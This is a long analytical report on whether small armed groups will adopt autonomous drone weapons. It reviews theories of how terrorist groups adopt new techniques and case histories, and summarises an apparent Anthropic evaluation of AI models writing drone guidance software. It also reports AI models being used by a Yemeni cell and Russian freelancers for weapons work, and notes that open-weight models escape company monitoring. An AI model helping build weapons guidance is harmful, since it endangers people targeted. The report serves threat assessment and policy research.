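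Small actors could get autonomous weapons from the consumer market or from states that supply them. Ordinary camera drones meet nearly all of Cronin's conditions, which fits their rapid spread. Autonomous weapons meet only some of the conditions, because although the parts are cheap, making them work together isn't simple, and software that chooses its own targets is still close to the cutting edge. In the roundtable, Cronin expects small actors to use autonomous systems more. One reviewer reports that, in the book, Cronin considers such actors unlikely to get full artificial intelligence.

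The theory explains past successes better than it predicts the next one. Deborah Avant, another reviewer in the roundtable, objects that almost all the conditions also describe what makes a technology useful to everybody else. They fit the smartphone and the cordless drill about as well as the drone. They also have no weights or thresholds, so they can't show how simple autonomous targeting has to become before a militia adopts it. A review published by the American Physical Society adds that the book does not make a strong case that small actors could launch the attacks it warns about.

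### Why did only some groups adopt suicide bombing?

In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains adoption with two variables, which he calls adoption capacity theory. Financial intensity is the money and material that adoption requires. Organisational capital is the group's ability to change how it recruits, trains and plans. A group with the resources and the ability to reorganise will find adoption fairly easy, but a rich group that can't reorganise may fail to adopt even a cheap innovation.

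Suicide bombing is a good test of whether money or organisation limits adoption, because it required little money but placed heavy demands on the organisation. By one widely cited estimate, a device cost about 150 dollars, so almost any group could afford one. But a group had to find people willing to die, persuade them to go through with it, and train them differently, since they didn't need to learn how to escape or withstand interrogation.

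Horowitz started with 823 terrorist groups active at some point between 1968 and 2006 and kept the 233 that had attacked more than once and killed at least one person. Of these, 41 had used suicide attacks. Among religious groups, the estimated probability of adopting suicide attacks was 50 to 60 percent for those up to five years old, 27 percent at fifteen years and 15 percent at 22 years. In the fitted model, each extra year cuts the odds by about a tenth. For non-religious groups, the probability never exceeded 7.5 percent, and age made no clear difference.

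A strong link to al-Qaeda also multiplied the odds of adoption by about six, and nearly every adopter had a direct or indirect connection to an earlier one. Before the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa, al-Qaeda sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah despite the two groups' religious differences. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians to Lebanon, most of them Hamas members, and some apparently trained there with Hezbollah.

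The result on age has a serious problem, because Horowitz measured a group's age as the number of years between its founding and 2006, even if it had collapsed long before. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz’s “Adoption Capacity and the Spread of Suicide Bombing”*, point out that groups founded in 1983 and 2005 would get ages of 23 and 1 even if each had lasted a single year. The variable therefore measures how recently a group began. Eighteen of the 41 adopters appeared after the September 11 attacks in 2001, when suicide bombing was already famous, and they may simply have wanted to copy it.

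Gilli and Gilli also object that Horowitz assumed every group had an interest in suicide attacks, and so treated every group that didn't adopt them as unable to. When they added a measure of how heavily mechanised each group's enemy was, as a proxy for the incentive to adopt, the organisational variable lost statistical significance in seven of nine models. Horowitz replied that suicide bombers usually hit fixed sites such as police stations, and that the number of armoured vehicles an army owns is a poor guide to how well it guards those sites. His criticism of their measure is fair, but it doesn't answer their objection to his own. The evidence on connections between groups holds up better. Horowitz accepts that some groups may have looked for teachers only after deciding to adopt, but those groups still needed teachers.

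The same difficulty affects any explanation of why small actors lack autonomous weapons. A group may lack them because it cannot build them or because it does not want them, and counting groups does not show which reason applies.

Even so, the theory is useful for forecasting because it distinguishes sustaining innovations, which improve what an organisation already does, from disruptive ones, which require new routines and threaten people whose standing depends on the old ones. Experienced groups tend to be good at sustaining innovations. For a group that already flies FPV drones, terminal guidance looks like a sustaining innovation, since the pilot still finds the target and only the last seconds change. Onboard target selection is more disruptive because it makes pilots less important and software testers more important. On this view, established drone units should adopt terminal guidance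 first, while newer groups with no pilot corps to protect would be more open to full autonomy.

The use of ordinary drones offers weak evidence that younger groups adopt new techniques faster. In Mali, the FLA, which took its present form only in late 2024, moved to new techniques faster than JNIM, which dates from 2017. But the FLA grew out of older separatist movements and says it had Ukrainian training, so its youth may have had little to do with its speed.

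### Know-how that instructions leave out

Al-Qaeda sent people to learn Hezbollah's methods in person when it could have read about them, which suggests that they needed something written accounts could not give them. Brian Jackson, a researcher on terrorist groups, separates explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which they gain by practice. Broekaert and Clarke illustrate this with 3D-printed weapons, for which a manual is explicit knowledge and the experience of designing, printing and testing them is tacit. In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), Michael Kenney similarly distinguishes abstract technical knowledge from practical experience, and he disputes the common view that the internet lets terrorists train for attacks without real camps and practice.

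If this research is right, autonomous weapons will spread more slowly than the availability of published code and instructions suggests. Groups that have somewhere to practise or someone to teach them should adopt the weapons first, and adoption should then spread through personal connections. Isolated individuals would adopt them last, unless somebody sells a finished product that takes no practical knowledge to use.

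The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of how far money and education can take a group. In the early 1990s it had assets usually estimated in the hundreds of millions of dollars, its own buildings and laboratories, and members with university training in chemistry, biology and medicine. Its biological weapons programme failed, and the agents it released are not known to have killed anyone. It tried to mass-produce rifles but completed very few. It did make a nerve agent and used it to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, but its members released the agent in person and by a crude method.

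A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, reconstructed Aum's programmes for CNAS in 2011. They found that the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested, that the sect persistently struggled to spread agents effectively, and that failures came before or alongside every success. The sect's strict hierarchy helped start the programmes but distorted their development, because leaders misjudged what was working.

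Aum fits the argument about tacit knowledge well, since its scientists knew the theory but struggled with production and delivery. It also fits Cronin's theory, because a nerve agent is very far from a consumer product. It fits Horowitz's theory less well, since that theory predicts that a young, rich group would do well. Adoption capacity may better explain which groups commit to something new than which of them master it.

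Aum's experience probably makes building autonomous weapons look harder than it is. Developers can safely test recognition software repeatedly in simulation or on recorded video, while Aum's chemists risked poisoning themselves. Companies also improve cameras, processors and drones every year for ordinary customers, and Aum had no comparable help. But Aum also shows that an unusually determined group may pursue a weapon for years when easier ones are available, so averages across hundreds of groups are a poor guide to what such a group will do.

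### How early failures turn into working weapons

Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019), in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, describe adoption as a curve with four stages.

1. **Early adoption.** A group tries a new technology and mostly does badly with it.
2. **Iteration.** Companies improve the product for their customers, and the group improves its own methods alongside them.
3. **Breakthrough.** The group's success rate rises sharply.
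4. **Competition.** Governments and companies develop countermeasures, and each side tries to stay ahead of the other.

The curve is based on two cases. Islamic State's first recruiters on social media had poor security, and the police arrested many of the people they contacted. The group's later "virtual planners" were much more successful. The second case is drones, which were too expensive, unreliable or complicated for armed groups until manufacturers improved them. The groups' success with drones led to a new counter-drone industry, which had 155 manufacturers selling 235 different systems by 2018.

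Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues compare a group making its early attempts to a company that releases an imperfect product and improves it after customers respond. Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear (2020), in *Terrorists and Technological Innovation*, likewise call botched attacks a learning process. This account fits a group that holds territory, but it fits cells in Europe and the United States much less well because a failed attempt there usually ends in arrest, leaving nobody to try again, as happened with Philippi, the Nashville plotter.

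Their report also made forecasts for the next five years, some of which can now be checked. It judged AI systems on whether they would be cheap, available and easy to use, and whether they suited what groups already did. Deepfakes and chatbots met both criteria, so the report rated their adoption as likely. It rated the adoption of recognition software, including drones that automatically track people or objects, as only possible, because the software needed a lot of computing power and a network of cameras. These forecasts held up well. Broekaert and Clarke date Islamic State supporters' experiments with generative AI to about 2023, and an AI-generated newsreader appeared in their propaganda after the Moscow concert hall attack of March 2024. No armed group is known to have used recognition software to aim a weapon in those five years.

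The report was less accurate about vehicles. It predicted that groups were likely to exploit remote-controlled and autonomous vehicle technology, perhaps for car bombs, but no confirmed attack with a self-driving car followed. It also doubted that groups would adopt recognition software because of the computing power required, and that reason is now dated. By 2022 Russell was describing processors light enough to fly on a small drone, but groups still hadn't adopted the software, so computing power cannot have been the only obstacle.

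The failed rocket test by the cell in Yemen fits the first stage of the curve, but it would fit an abandoned project equally well. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues say that the pattern isn't deterministic and that success is not inevitable. They don't say how long any stage lasts or how to distinguish a group that is learning from one that is making no progress, so the curve is compatible with almost any outcome.

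### The Provisional IRA's bombs and mortars

The Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland from 1969 until the 1990s, refined its weapons over many years. It built a long series of home-made mortars, the first of which were inaccurate and dangerous to the people firing them. In February 1985 its mortars killed nine police officers at a station in Newry. In February 1991 it fired on Downing Street during a cabinet meeting, and one bomb exploded in the garden. Three years later, after more than twenty years of development, its mortar bombs landed at Heathrow airport but none exploded. The group also kept changing the triggers on its other bombs as the British army learned to jam the radio signals that set them off.

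The group's organisation helped it do this. It ran like a small army, with brigades, a headquarters and its own research and training, and studied other armed movements when it reorganised in the 1970s. Jackson, whose case study Horowitz draws on, found that it judged operations by the safety of its members, casualties among the security forces, economic damage, public reaction and the avoidance of civilian deaths. Horowitz concludes that it excelled at sustaining innovations but did not adopt suicide attacks. In 1990, though, it forced people to drive bombs to army checkpoints by threatening their families, which caused widespread revulsion.

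Horowitz thinks these criteria were probably the main obstacle to suicide attacks, more than the group's age or command structure. An organisation that puts its members' survival first has little reason to adopt a tactic that kills them. The same criteria would make terminal guidance attractive to a group like this, since it protects the pilot and lets a person choose the target. A drone that picked out people by itself would endanger civilians and the group's reputation. The group's reluctance to use one would come from its preferences, so better software would remove only some of it.

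The Provisional IRA had a few hundred active members at a time, operated for decades and could retreat across a border. Few small actors have all of these advantages. But its experience suggests that a capable group can keep improving a familiar weapon for twenty years without moving to a different kind.

### What makes a group try something new?

Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues see survival as the main pressure to innovate. Groups decline if they don't adapt to the police and the army, and those competing for money and recruits need to impress supporters. Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, separates factors internal to a group from outside enablers, with drones as the main case. In a 2007 book, Adam Dolnik compared four groups, including Aum, on factors such as ideology, attachment to particular weapons, openness to new ideas and the countermeasures they faced. He found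 that truly innovative groups are rare, and CSIS reached a similar conclusion in 2026.

Assaf Moghadam, who studied al-Qaeda's innovations, gives more weight to opportunity and to individuals. According to Broekaert and Clarke, he argues that a new technology can itself set off innovation, and that some groups work with terrorist entrepreneurs, people who bring an idea to an organisation that has the means to carry it out. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed did this when he took the plan for the September 11 attacks to Osama bin Laden. The Russian freelancers who wrote targeting software in 2026 resemble such entrepreneurs in having skills that a larger organisation might want. If Moghadam is right, the first autonomous attack will depend heavily on who happens to meet whom, and a forecast based on the average militia will fail to predict it.

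In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), Gilli and Gilli offer the clearest alternative to theories that explain adoption by a group's capacity. They argue that groups adopted suicide attacks because they needed a way to get past technologically superior enemies. If the same reasoning applies to drones, groups will adopt onboard guidance only where jamming stops pilots from controlling their drones.

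Myanmar is a fairly direct test of this argument. The army's jammers gave resistance groups as strong a reason to adopt autonomous weapons as any small actor has had, yet many responded by using drones less, so incentive alone was not enough. It may still be necessary, as the cartels' lack of interest in precise targeting suggests.

### What does the record leave out?

These theories all rest mainly on innovations that people noticed. Cronin says in Law and colleagues that she chose dynamite and the Kalashnikov because they were "standout technologies", and the four-stage curve is based on two technologies that armed groups eventually used very well. Cronin partly corrects for this by also asking why some rival explosives and firearms failed to catch on. But researchers who study mainly successes will tend to conclude that early failure leads to breakthrough, because the failures that led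 nowhere left little trace.

Horowitz's data omit failures in a different way. His rule for inclusion removed 590 of the 823 groups. That was sensible for his purpose, because some of them had barely existed. But the rule would also have removed a group that spent two years on an ambitious weapon and killed nobody. Gina Ligon and Michael Logan, in a 2019 collection also called *On the Horizon*, say that limited data leave it unclear which findings about creativity apply to terrorism.

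Secret projects are also missing from the public record, but they probably skew it less than failed ones do, because routine use of a working weapon is hard to hide, while a failed project can stay hidden for good. The public knows about the Yemeni cell's failed rocket test only because its members asked Claude about it. There have therefore likely been more attempts at autonomous weapons than are known, with a lower success rate.

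The samples are also small. Dolnik studied four groups. Horowitz had 41 adopters and used eleven variables in his fullest model, though a common rule of thumb is to have about ten adopters per variable. The rule is rough, but it suggests that his exact percentages deserve little confidence. Becker, Greenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Lethal Adaptation or Overpriced Junk?*, instead interviewed twenty experts about why some violent groups use geospatial technologies. The experts emphasised barriers to adoption and the groups' technical capability. Their opinions are informed, but people who study the same few famous cases are likely to share blind spots.

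This kind of evidence can support a general statement, such as that groups with teachers adopt sooner than groups without them, but not a date or probability for the first autonomous attack by a militia. CREST's *emerging tech and terrorism adoption patterns and implications* accepts that many terrorist groups are mid-to-late adopters but points to an exception, the white supremacist Louis Beam, who was using computers for the movement in 1984, when fewer than one in ten Americans owned one. Beam's innovation was in communication, where failed experiments cost little and kill no one.

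### Never, or only later?

None of the theories implies that autonomous weapons will never reach small actors, though several imply that particular groups will never adopt them, as the Provisional IRA never adopted suicide bombing. The most useful differences between the theories are in what would end the delay and what evidence would count against each theory.

| Explanation | What would end the delay | What would count against it |
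|---|---|---|
| Lethal empowerment (Cronin) | Cheap, simple guidance on general sale | Such products stay on sale for years and no group uses them |
| Adoption capacity (Horowitz) | A first adopter that teaches others | An old, bureaucratic group adopts full autonomy first, without outside links |
| Tacit knowledge (Jackson, Kenney) | Training, or a product that needs none | An isolated novice succeeds without practice |
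| Four-stage curve (Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues) | Years of trial alongside improving products | Very little, since it sets no deadlines |
| Tactical incentives (Gilli and Gilli) | Defences that defeat human pilots | Groups with plenty of pilots and no jamming adopt anyway |

Ordinary camera drones have been able to follow a moving person or car for about a decade, but no confirmed attack by a small actor has depended on that ability. This counts somewhat against a simple reading of Cronin's theory of lethal empowerment. Cronin could reasonably reply that hitting a moving target is much harder than filming one, and that dependable guidance is still not simple or common.

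The explanations based on capacity and know-how also suggest that autonomous weapons will spread unevenly. Before Hezbollah's first suicide attack in 1982, no group had run a modern suicide bombing campaign. By 2006, fifty groups in Horowitz's data had used the tactic, and most had learned it from others. The long period with almost no cases was therefore poor evidence about what would happen once a skilled group began to teach. The Houthis, with their workshops and ties to other armed groups, could plausibly teach others to use autonomous drones. However, those fifty groups were only about 6 percent of the 823 in the data. The share was higher among groups that survived long enough to have the choice, but most of them still did not adopt this cheap and notorious tactic.

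Tactical incentives are the only explanation under which the delay could last indefinitely, because cheaper software doesn't create a need for autonomy. On this view, the cartels that bomb villages would keep using human pilots as long as nobody stopped them.

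## Is engineering skill the bottleneck, and has AI removed it?

A shortage of engineering skill probably held small actors back until about 2026, mainly in writing the software that steers a weapon to its target. AI has since made simple versions of that software much easier to write. It has helped far less with the rest of the work, such as building the aircraft, testing them and keeping a trained team together.

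A group needs several skills to field a drone that guides itself. Someone has to fly drones, if only to test them and bring them within range of a target. Someone has to assemble the aircraft or adapt a commercial one. A programmer has to write or adapt guidance software that can track a target in shaky video and correct the drone's course many times a second. And people have to test the weapon in the field, work out why it missed and fix the problem.

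Many armed groups can assemble and fly drones, as groups in Myanmar and the Sahel have done. They have shown much less ability to write guidance software. The only small teams publicly known to have tried recently, the weapons cell in Yemen and the Russian freelancers, both relied on AI. Armed groups do test their weapons, but mostly ones that a person controls. A pilot whose drone misses usually has some idea why, but a self-guided drone may miss because its software lost the target, steered badly or acted on a faulty sensor reading, and a video of the crash may not show which.

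### Pilots can learn in months

The best evidence on flying skill comes from the Sahel. Lyammouri and Milnes graded the operators in attacks for which the reports gave enough detail. In 2024, about 71 percent were basic, meaning they could manage stable flight and simple observation, and only 3 percent were advanced, meaning they could strike precisely and operate under pressure from defenders. In 2025, 43 percent were basic, 41 percent were intermediate and 16 percent were advanced.

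These figures may exaggerate how quickly individual pilots improved. The FLA, whose pilots are unusually good, began its drone attacks only in the second half of 2024, so its arrival would have raised the average even if nobody else had improved. Groups also prefer to publish footage of their successes, and an AI model extracted the details of each attack from press and online reports before analysts reviewed them. Still, the change in a single year is large, and it fits Lyammouri and Milnes's training estimates. They estimate that JNIM prepared for its first bombing in 2023 in about three months. Their estimate for the Gao attack works out to about 480 hours, or twelve 40-hour weeks, and ten practice drones for each of the 18 pilots.

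A group can train a good pilot within months, whereas a programmer usually needs years to learn to write reliable guidance software. Training also provides much of the accuracy expected from such software. Lyammouri and Milnes cite Ukrainian data in which skilled pilots hit their targets two to three times as often as novices. A commander who wants more hits and faces few jammers would do better to train pilots than to look for a programmer. Autonomous weapons may thus be rare both because few people can build them and because the piloting skill that can replace them is fairly common.

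### Islamic State's lost engineers

Scarce skills are also easy to lose, as the decline of Islamic State's car bombs during the battle of Mosul in 2017 shows. The group used to build them in small garages and workshops, but by 2014 its conquests let it produce them on an industrial scale, according to Musings on Iraq (2019), a blog that interviewed the car-bomb researcher Hugo Kaaman. Broekaert and Clarke argue that the group lost practical know-how that nobody had written down because so many of its engineers died.

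The engineers' deaths can't be the whole explanation, because the group was at the same time losing the workshops, supplies and room to test that its industrial production depended on. Its drone campaign collapsed in the same year, apparently for similar reasons. No one has separated these causes, and doing so would be difficult, since an army besieging a city destroys workshops and kills engineers together.

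Some of the knowledge survived the deaths of the engineers in Mosul. The Middle East Institute, which published Kaaman's study, reports that Islamic State shared its advanced vehicle-bomb designs with branches as far away as Nigeria and the Philippines. This does not show whether those branches built the bombs as well as the original engineers had.

Much of a guidance programmer's skill, unlike a bomb-maker's, ends up in the code, which a group can copy and keep after the programmer dies. The Yemeni cell similarly kept its simulation toolkit after Anthropic banned its accounts. An AI system that can explain and repair the code would make losing a programmer even less serious. AI therefore makes this skill easier to acquire and less likely to be lost, but it does much less to replace a dead mechanic.

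### Can AI write the guidance software?

The most direct evidence is in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published in September alongside its account of the Yemeni and Russian cases. For part of the paper, Anthropic tested whether four of its own models (Opus 5, Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and the weaker Sonnet 5) and one Chinese model, Kimi K3, could write flight software for armed drones. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, where no company can monitor or ban them.

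Each model received a written task and a small simulated quadcopter with a camera and imperfect sensors, flying in simulated wind. It wrote the flight software, launched the drone and then got roughly the information an engineer would have after a test flight, including the result, the flight path and camera images. It could then change the software and launch again, up to a total of 12 launches in most trials and 15 in one task. Conditions varied from launch to launch so that a model could not memorise one scenario, but every model faced the same set of conditions.

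Anthropic set three tasks:

- **Target guidance.** The drone starts in the air a few hundred metres from a vehicle that the test has already marked in the first picture, and the software must fly it into the vehicle.
- **Payload drop.** The software must find a target roughly ahead of the drone and release a simulated payload as close to it as possible.
- **Navigation.** The software must fly a route to a destination although the GPS signal may fail or give false positions at any time.

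The guidance task tests terminal guidance by reproducing the moment when a human pilot hands control to the machine. Anthropic ran it in nine settings, which differed in how the vehicle moved, how visible it was and what surrounded it. Each model made 60 launches in each setting, 540 in total.

The table gives the share of launches that hit the vehicle and, for the payload task, the share of flights whose typical miss was within five metres.

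| Model | Guidance: parked, brightly coloured vehicle | Guidance: same vehicle at road speed | Guidance: all nine settings | Drop: still target | Drop: slowly moving target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% | Nearly all | 76% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% | 92% | 77% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% | Nearly all | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 83% | 53% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% | 92% | Under half |

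Hit rates on the guidance task fell quickly as the vehicle became harder to see. When its dull colour blended into the background, only Opus 5 hit it, on 8 percent of launches. No model succeeded consistently when the vehicle was camouflaged or evading, or when there were parked decoys. Adding roadside clutter and changes of speed reduced Opus 5's hit rate from 47 to 30 percent. Nearly all of Kimi K3's few hits were on the parked, brightly coloured vehicle.

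The payload task was easier. Even Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 could usually hit a still target, and the three strongest models did fairly well against a slow one. Against a camouflaged car zig-zagging among obstacles, Mythos Preview landed its payload within five metres on 53 percent of flights, Opus 5 on 44 percent and Mythos 5 on 30 percent. These three did worst when the target wove about in gusty wind. Opus 5 succeeded on 28 percent of those flights, Mythos 5 on 7 percent, Mythos Preview on 4 percent and the other two models on almost none.

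In the navigation task, every model except Sonnet 5 reached the destination when GPS worked normally, usually to within a metre or two. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5's drone typically finished 15 to 20 metres away, and about a third of its flights ended within five metres. The Mythos models' drones finished just under 30 metres away, and those of Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 more than 100 metres away. All the models did badly when the GPS position drifted slowly, and none succeeded in the hardest setting.

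### How far can the simulated results be trusted?

Anthropic thinks the results are "better interpreted as a floor rather than a ceiling". The models had no internet connection, no library of finished solutions and no person to help study the flight data. It also thinks a human partner could correct many of the weaker models' mistakes through web research and real test flights. The guidance task's score also understates how good the models' final software was, because it counts every launch in the trial, including the early failures, while an attacker would use only the last version. The navigation task avoided this problem by scoring only five new flights after the 12 development flights.

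In some ways, the task was harder in the simulation than it would be in reality. Camouflage works better in simple graphics than outdoors, and real weapons can carry better cameras and specialised equipment that would prevent some of the failures.

In other ways the simulation was easier. Its pictures were far simpler than real camera images, so the software didn't have to cope with the glare, smoke, dirt on the lens and vibration that spoil recognition in the field. Simulated drones also don't have assembly faults, such as a badly fitted motor. Anthropic accepts that there is no substitute for hardware testing if a weapon has to work on a battlefield.

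The word "floor" therefore seems right for the ability to write software, since a person working with one of these models would very likely get better software than the model produced alone. It seems misleading for the ability to build a weapon, because the results provide little evidence about whether that person would end up with a drone that can hit a target.

The figures are also imprecise because each guidance setting had only five trials per model. The 12 launches within a trial tested successive versions of the same software, so one good or bad idea could affect most of them. The difference between 70 percent for Mythos Preview and 53 percent for Mythos 5 could easily be chance, but the gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is too large and consistent to be explained that way.

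Anthropic did not measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with AI than without it. A high score shows that a model can do a task, but its user might have managed it some other way. A group that already has a competent programmer might save some weeks. A group without one could gain a new ability but would be worse at judging whether the software worked. Uplift also depends on how easily the group could have bought or copied guidance software instead, which the test didn't measure.

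Kimi K3's results matter most for groups that want to avoid a company's monitoring. In September 2026, an open-weight model working alone could write software to drop something on a stationary or slow target, but could rarely write software to fly a drone into a moving vehicle. A group could try to use a stronger closed model, as the Yemeni cell did, but would risk being discovered and banned. Anthropic expects open models to catch up, and says the present gap "should not be mistaken for safety".

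As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of the tests with newer models. Models have improved steadily on these tasks, so the September figures are more likely too low than too high for the best AI now available.

If a model as recent as Sonnet 5 could barely write working guidance software, the chatbots that small actors had in 2024 and 2025 were presumably little use for it. Almost all recorded drone attacks by small actors happened before AI could do this work, so they can't show how these actors will behave now that AI can do at least part of it.

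### Does the help carry over to real machines?

Anthropic measured uplift directly in an earlier experiment, *Project Fetch* (2025), using a harmless task. It randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams that tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed more of the tasks, took about half as long, and was the only one to make substantial progress towards the final goal, a robot that fetched the ball without human control.

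That is a large effect, but it comes from one comparison between two teams of four. The participants worked for an AI company, so they knew much better than most people how to get useful work out of a model. An armed group's volunteers might gain less from the same tool, or more if they started with less skill.

In June 2026 Anthropic had Claude attempt the tasks alone. Claude could position the robot behind the ball to knock it back, but it controlled the movement poorly and, much like the human volunteers, failed to bring the ball back autonomously. A researcher with more robotics experience succeeded. Anthropic thinks current versions of Claude could very likely do it too, given more time and better supporting tools. The result is still a useful warning about guided weapons, because experience still counted most at the stage where the machine had to see an object and act on it.

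AI could replace the pilot instead of the programmer. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on civilian tasks for the technology company NAVER Cloud in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*. A model used the drone's camera images to decide where to fly, given only an instruction such as "go to the white car". The researchers tried ten models in simulation and flew some of the tests with real drones.

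The best performer overall, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, completed 64 percent of the single-drone tasks. It succeeded on 87.5 percent of attempts when the target was stationary and visible from the start, but on only 47.5 percent when it had to find a moving target first. The strong models recognised their targets but often lost moving ones because they took 1.4 to 3.5 seconds to decide on each action. GPT-5, the quickest of them, did better than Gemini on moving targets. The smallest models reacted faster but usually failed to report that they had arrived, which the test required.

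Park and colleagues then trained one small model further for flying, which raised its success rate from zero to 31 percent in simulation. On a real drone it beat the large models, because delays mattered more there. This suggests that the slowness of large models is not a lasting obstacle. But a specialist research team did the training, and small actors lack that kind of skill.

In another test, a single model directed four drones. Gemini succeeded on half of the tasks when it controlled all four drones itself, and on 93 percent when it gave instructions to four other AI pilots. At Gao the FLA needed 18 people for 25 drones, so a system like this could greatly reduce the number of trained people needed for a large attack. But the test was far from a real attack, since nobody was hiding, shooting or jamming, and the tasks allowed up to five minutes. The largest models also run on their companies'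 servers, so a drone that depends on one needs a data connection, which jammers can cut.

### What remains when software is cheap

Some analysts think the remaining obstacles are small for the attackers who matter most. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, argues that terrorists can accept targeting too imprecise for an army, so they can use simpler AI models. He thinks AI's effect on coding matters as much for the least skilled as for the most skilled, because it lets people who aren't engineers build things. He expects attacks with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons within the next few years. Fishman used to direct research at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. He now helps run a company that sells safety services to AI developers, and he declares this commercial interest.

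Anthropic's tests support part of this argument. In the guidance task, no model coped reliably with camouflage, evasion or decoys. Soldiers use these defences, but an unprepared target in a city would have none of them, so an attacker there would face conditions closer to the task's easier settings. A group willing to accept a weapon that often missed would also need less testing.

But Fishman's attacker still has to get aircraft and explosives and avoid the police, and writing code doesn't help with any of that. Better software would not have saved the Nashville or Pentagon plots, because both plotters relied on undercover agents for explosives.

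For groups with territory, the supply of drones is the more important limit, as Lyammouri and Milnes concluded for the Sahel. They contrast the groups there with Ukraine, which made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, and say that reaching such numbers takes a mobilised industry or a state sponsor. A shortage of drones makes autonomous weapons harder to develop, but it also gives a group a reason to want guidance software, because each drone becomes more valuable if it hits more often.

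Development uses up hardware too. The models in Anthropic's guidance test had 12 launches per trial and lost nothing when they crashed. A real programme that crashed on every launch would lose 12 drones in one trial, as many as Myanmar's resistance lost in the whole Meiktila operation. A group can avoid most of these crashes by practising in simulation, as the Yemeni cell did, though the cell's rocket still seems to have failed when it flew. Like the others in Anthropic's weapons cases, the cell's members already understood their hardware, so AI added software to an existing ability.

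Small actors vary in how well they use AI. Broekaert and Clarke examined advice on AI that the magazine of Islamic State's Afghan branch published in June 2025. They found it shallow and mostly banal, with suggestions such as asking a chatbot for business ideas that comply with Islamic law. The magazine had also declared using AI a religious duty, then retracted this as a mistake. A propaganda magazine is a poor guide to what a group's technicians know, but both the Yemeni cell and the Russian team used AI far more competently. The contrast suggests that AI gives the most help to people who already have some technical training.

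Organisation is the obstacle AI is least likely to remove soon. The attack at Gao needed an estimated 54 people besides the pilots to prepare and support it. Guidance software might have reduced the number of pilots, but people would still have had to smuggle in the aircraft, arm them, choose the targets and keep the plan secret. These jobs depend on trust, which a group builds over years of working together and can lose in one raid.

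AI should therefore matter most to groups that have aircraft, workshops and people but no programmers. The FLA and the Kachin Independence Army fit this description better than any cell in Europe. Their pilots can already hit their targets, so these groups will want the software mainly where jamming stops those pilots from flying.

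## How reliable are autonomous weapons in practice?

By late 2026, Ukraine and Russia were routinely using terminal guidance, and the available evidence suggests that it makes a hit several times more likely. Weapons that choose their own targets were still mostly in testing after almost five years of full-scale war, the largest trial such weapons have had. Ukraine alone claims 819,737 drone strikes on Russian military targets in 2025, or about 2,250 a day (Army Technology, 2026). Tasks that both states still find difficult after this much practice will probably be harder for a militia.

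### Who still flies the drones?

People still choose the target in nearly all drone attacks in Ukraine, and they probably steer most drones all the way to it. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) reports that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million that the country built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have such guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). Neither Ukraine nor Russia appears to have published a count of the AI-guided drones it has bought since.

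The technology has spread since then. The defence journalist David Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates its large-scale use to 2025 on Ukrainian FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. But many drones avoid jamming in another way, through a fibre-optic cable that lets a pilot steer until impact. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) puts fibre-optic drones at 32 percent of Ukraine's drones and 24 percent of Russia's, though these figures are rough. If they are about right, and fibre-optic drones do without terminal guidance, no more than about two thirds of Ukraine's drones could have it. The real share is probably a good deal lower, because many radio-controlled drones lack terminal guidance too.

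Vitaliy Goncharuk, who used to chair a Ukrainian committee on AI, thinks Russia made the better choice by scaling up fibre-optic drones first. He called them "far more effective than AI-based targeting" in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, apparently published in the second half of 2025.

### What does terminal guidance add?

The last few hundred metres are often the hardest for a pilot, because jammers on or near the target are strongest there and a low-flying drone easily drops out of radio contact. Terminal guidance lets the drone cover this stretch without a link. The Insider's *General AI* reports that the Hornet, a fixed-wing drone from a company founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, usually locks on from 300 to 500 metres. Most vehicle-mounted jammers have little effect on it at that distance.

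The most widely repeated figures come from the CSIS study of Ukraine. It reports that AI-enabled navigation raises the success rate of a strike from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so that a strike takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The study also calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but that is true only for units that started near 20 percent, since a rise from 10 to 70 percent would be sevenfold.

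These are estimates rather than measurements. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, so many of its informants had built the software or paid for it. Its definition of success is also generous, because Ukrainian forces expect these drones only to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Neither army appears to have published a trial comparing the same crews on similar targets with and without the software. The software probably does help, since Ukraine has kept expanding its use, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

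Hit rates also change as defences change. Max Makarchuk, who leads AI work at Ukraine's state defence technology accelerator, told Euromaidan Press that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. An estimate from early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to the hit rate of either kind of drone in late 2026.

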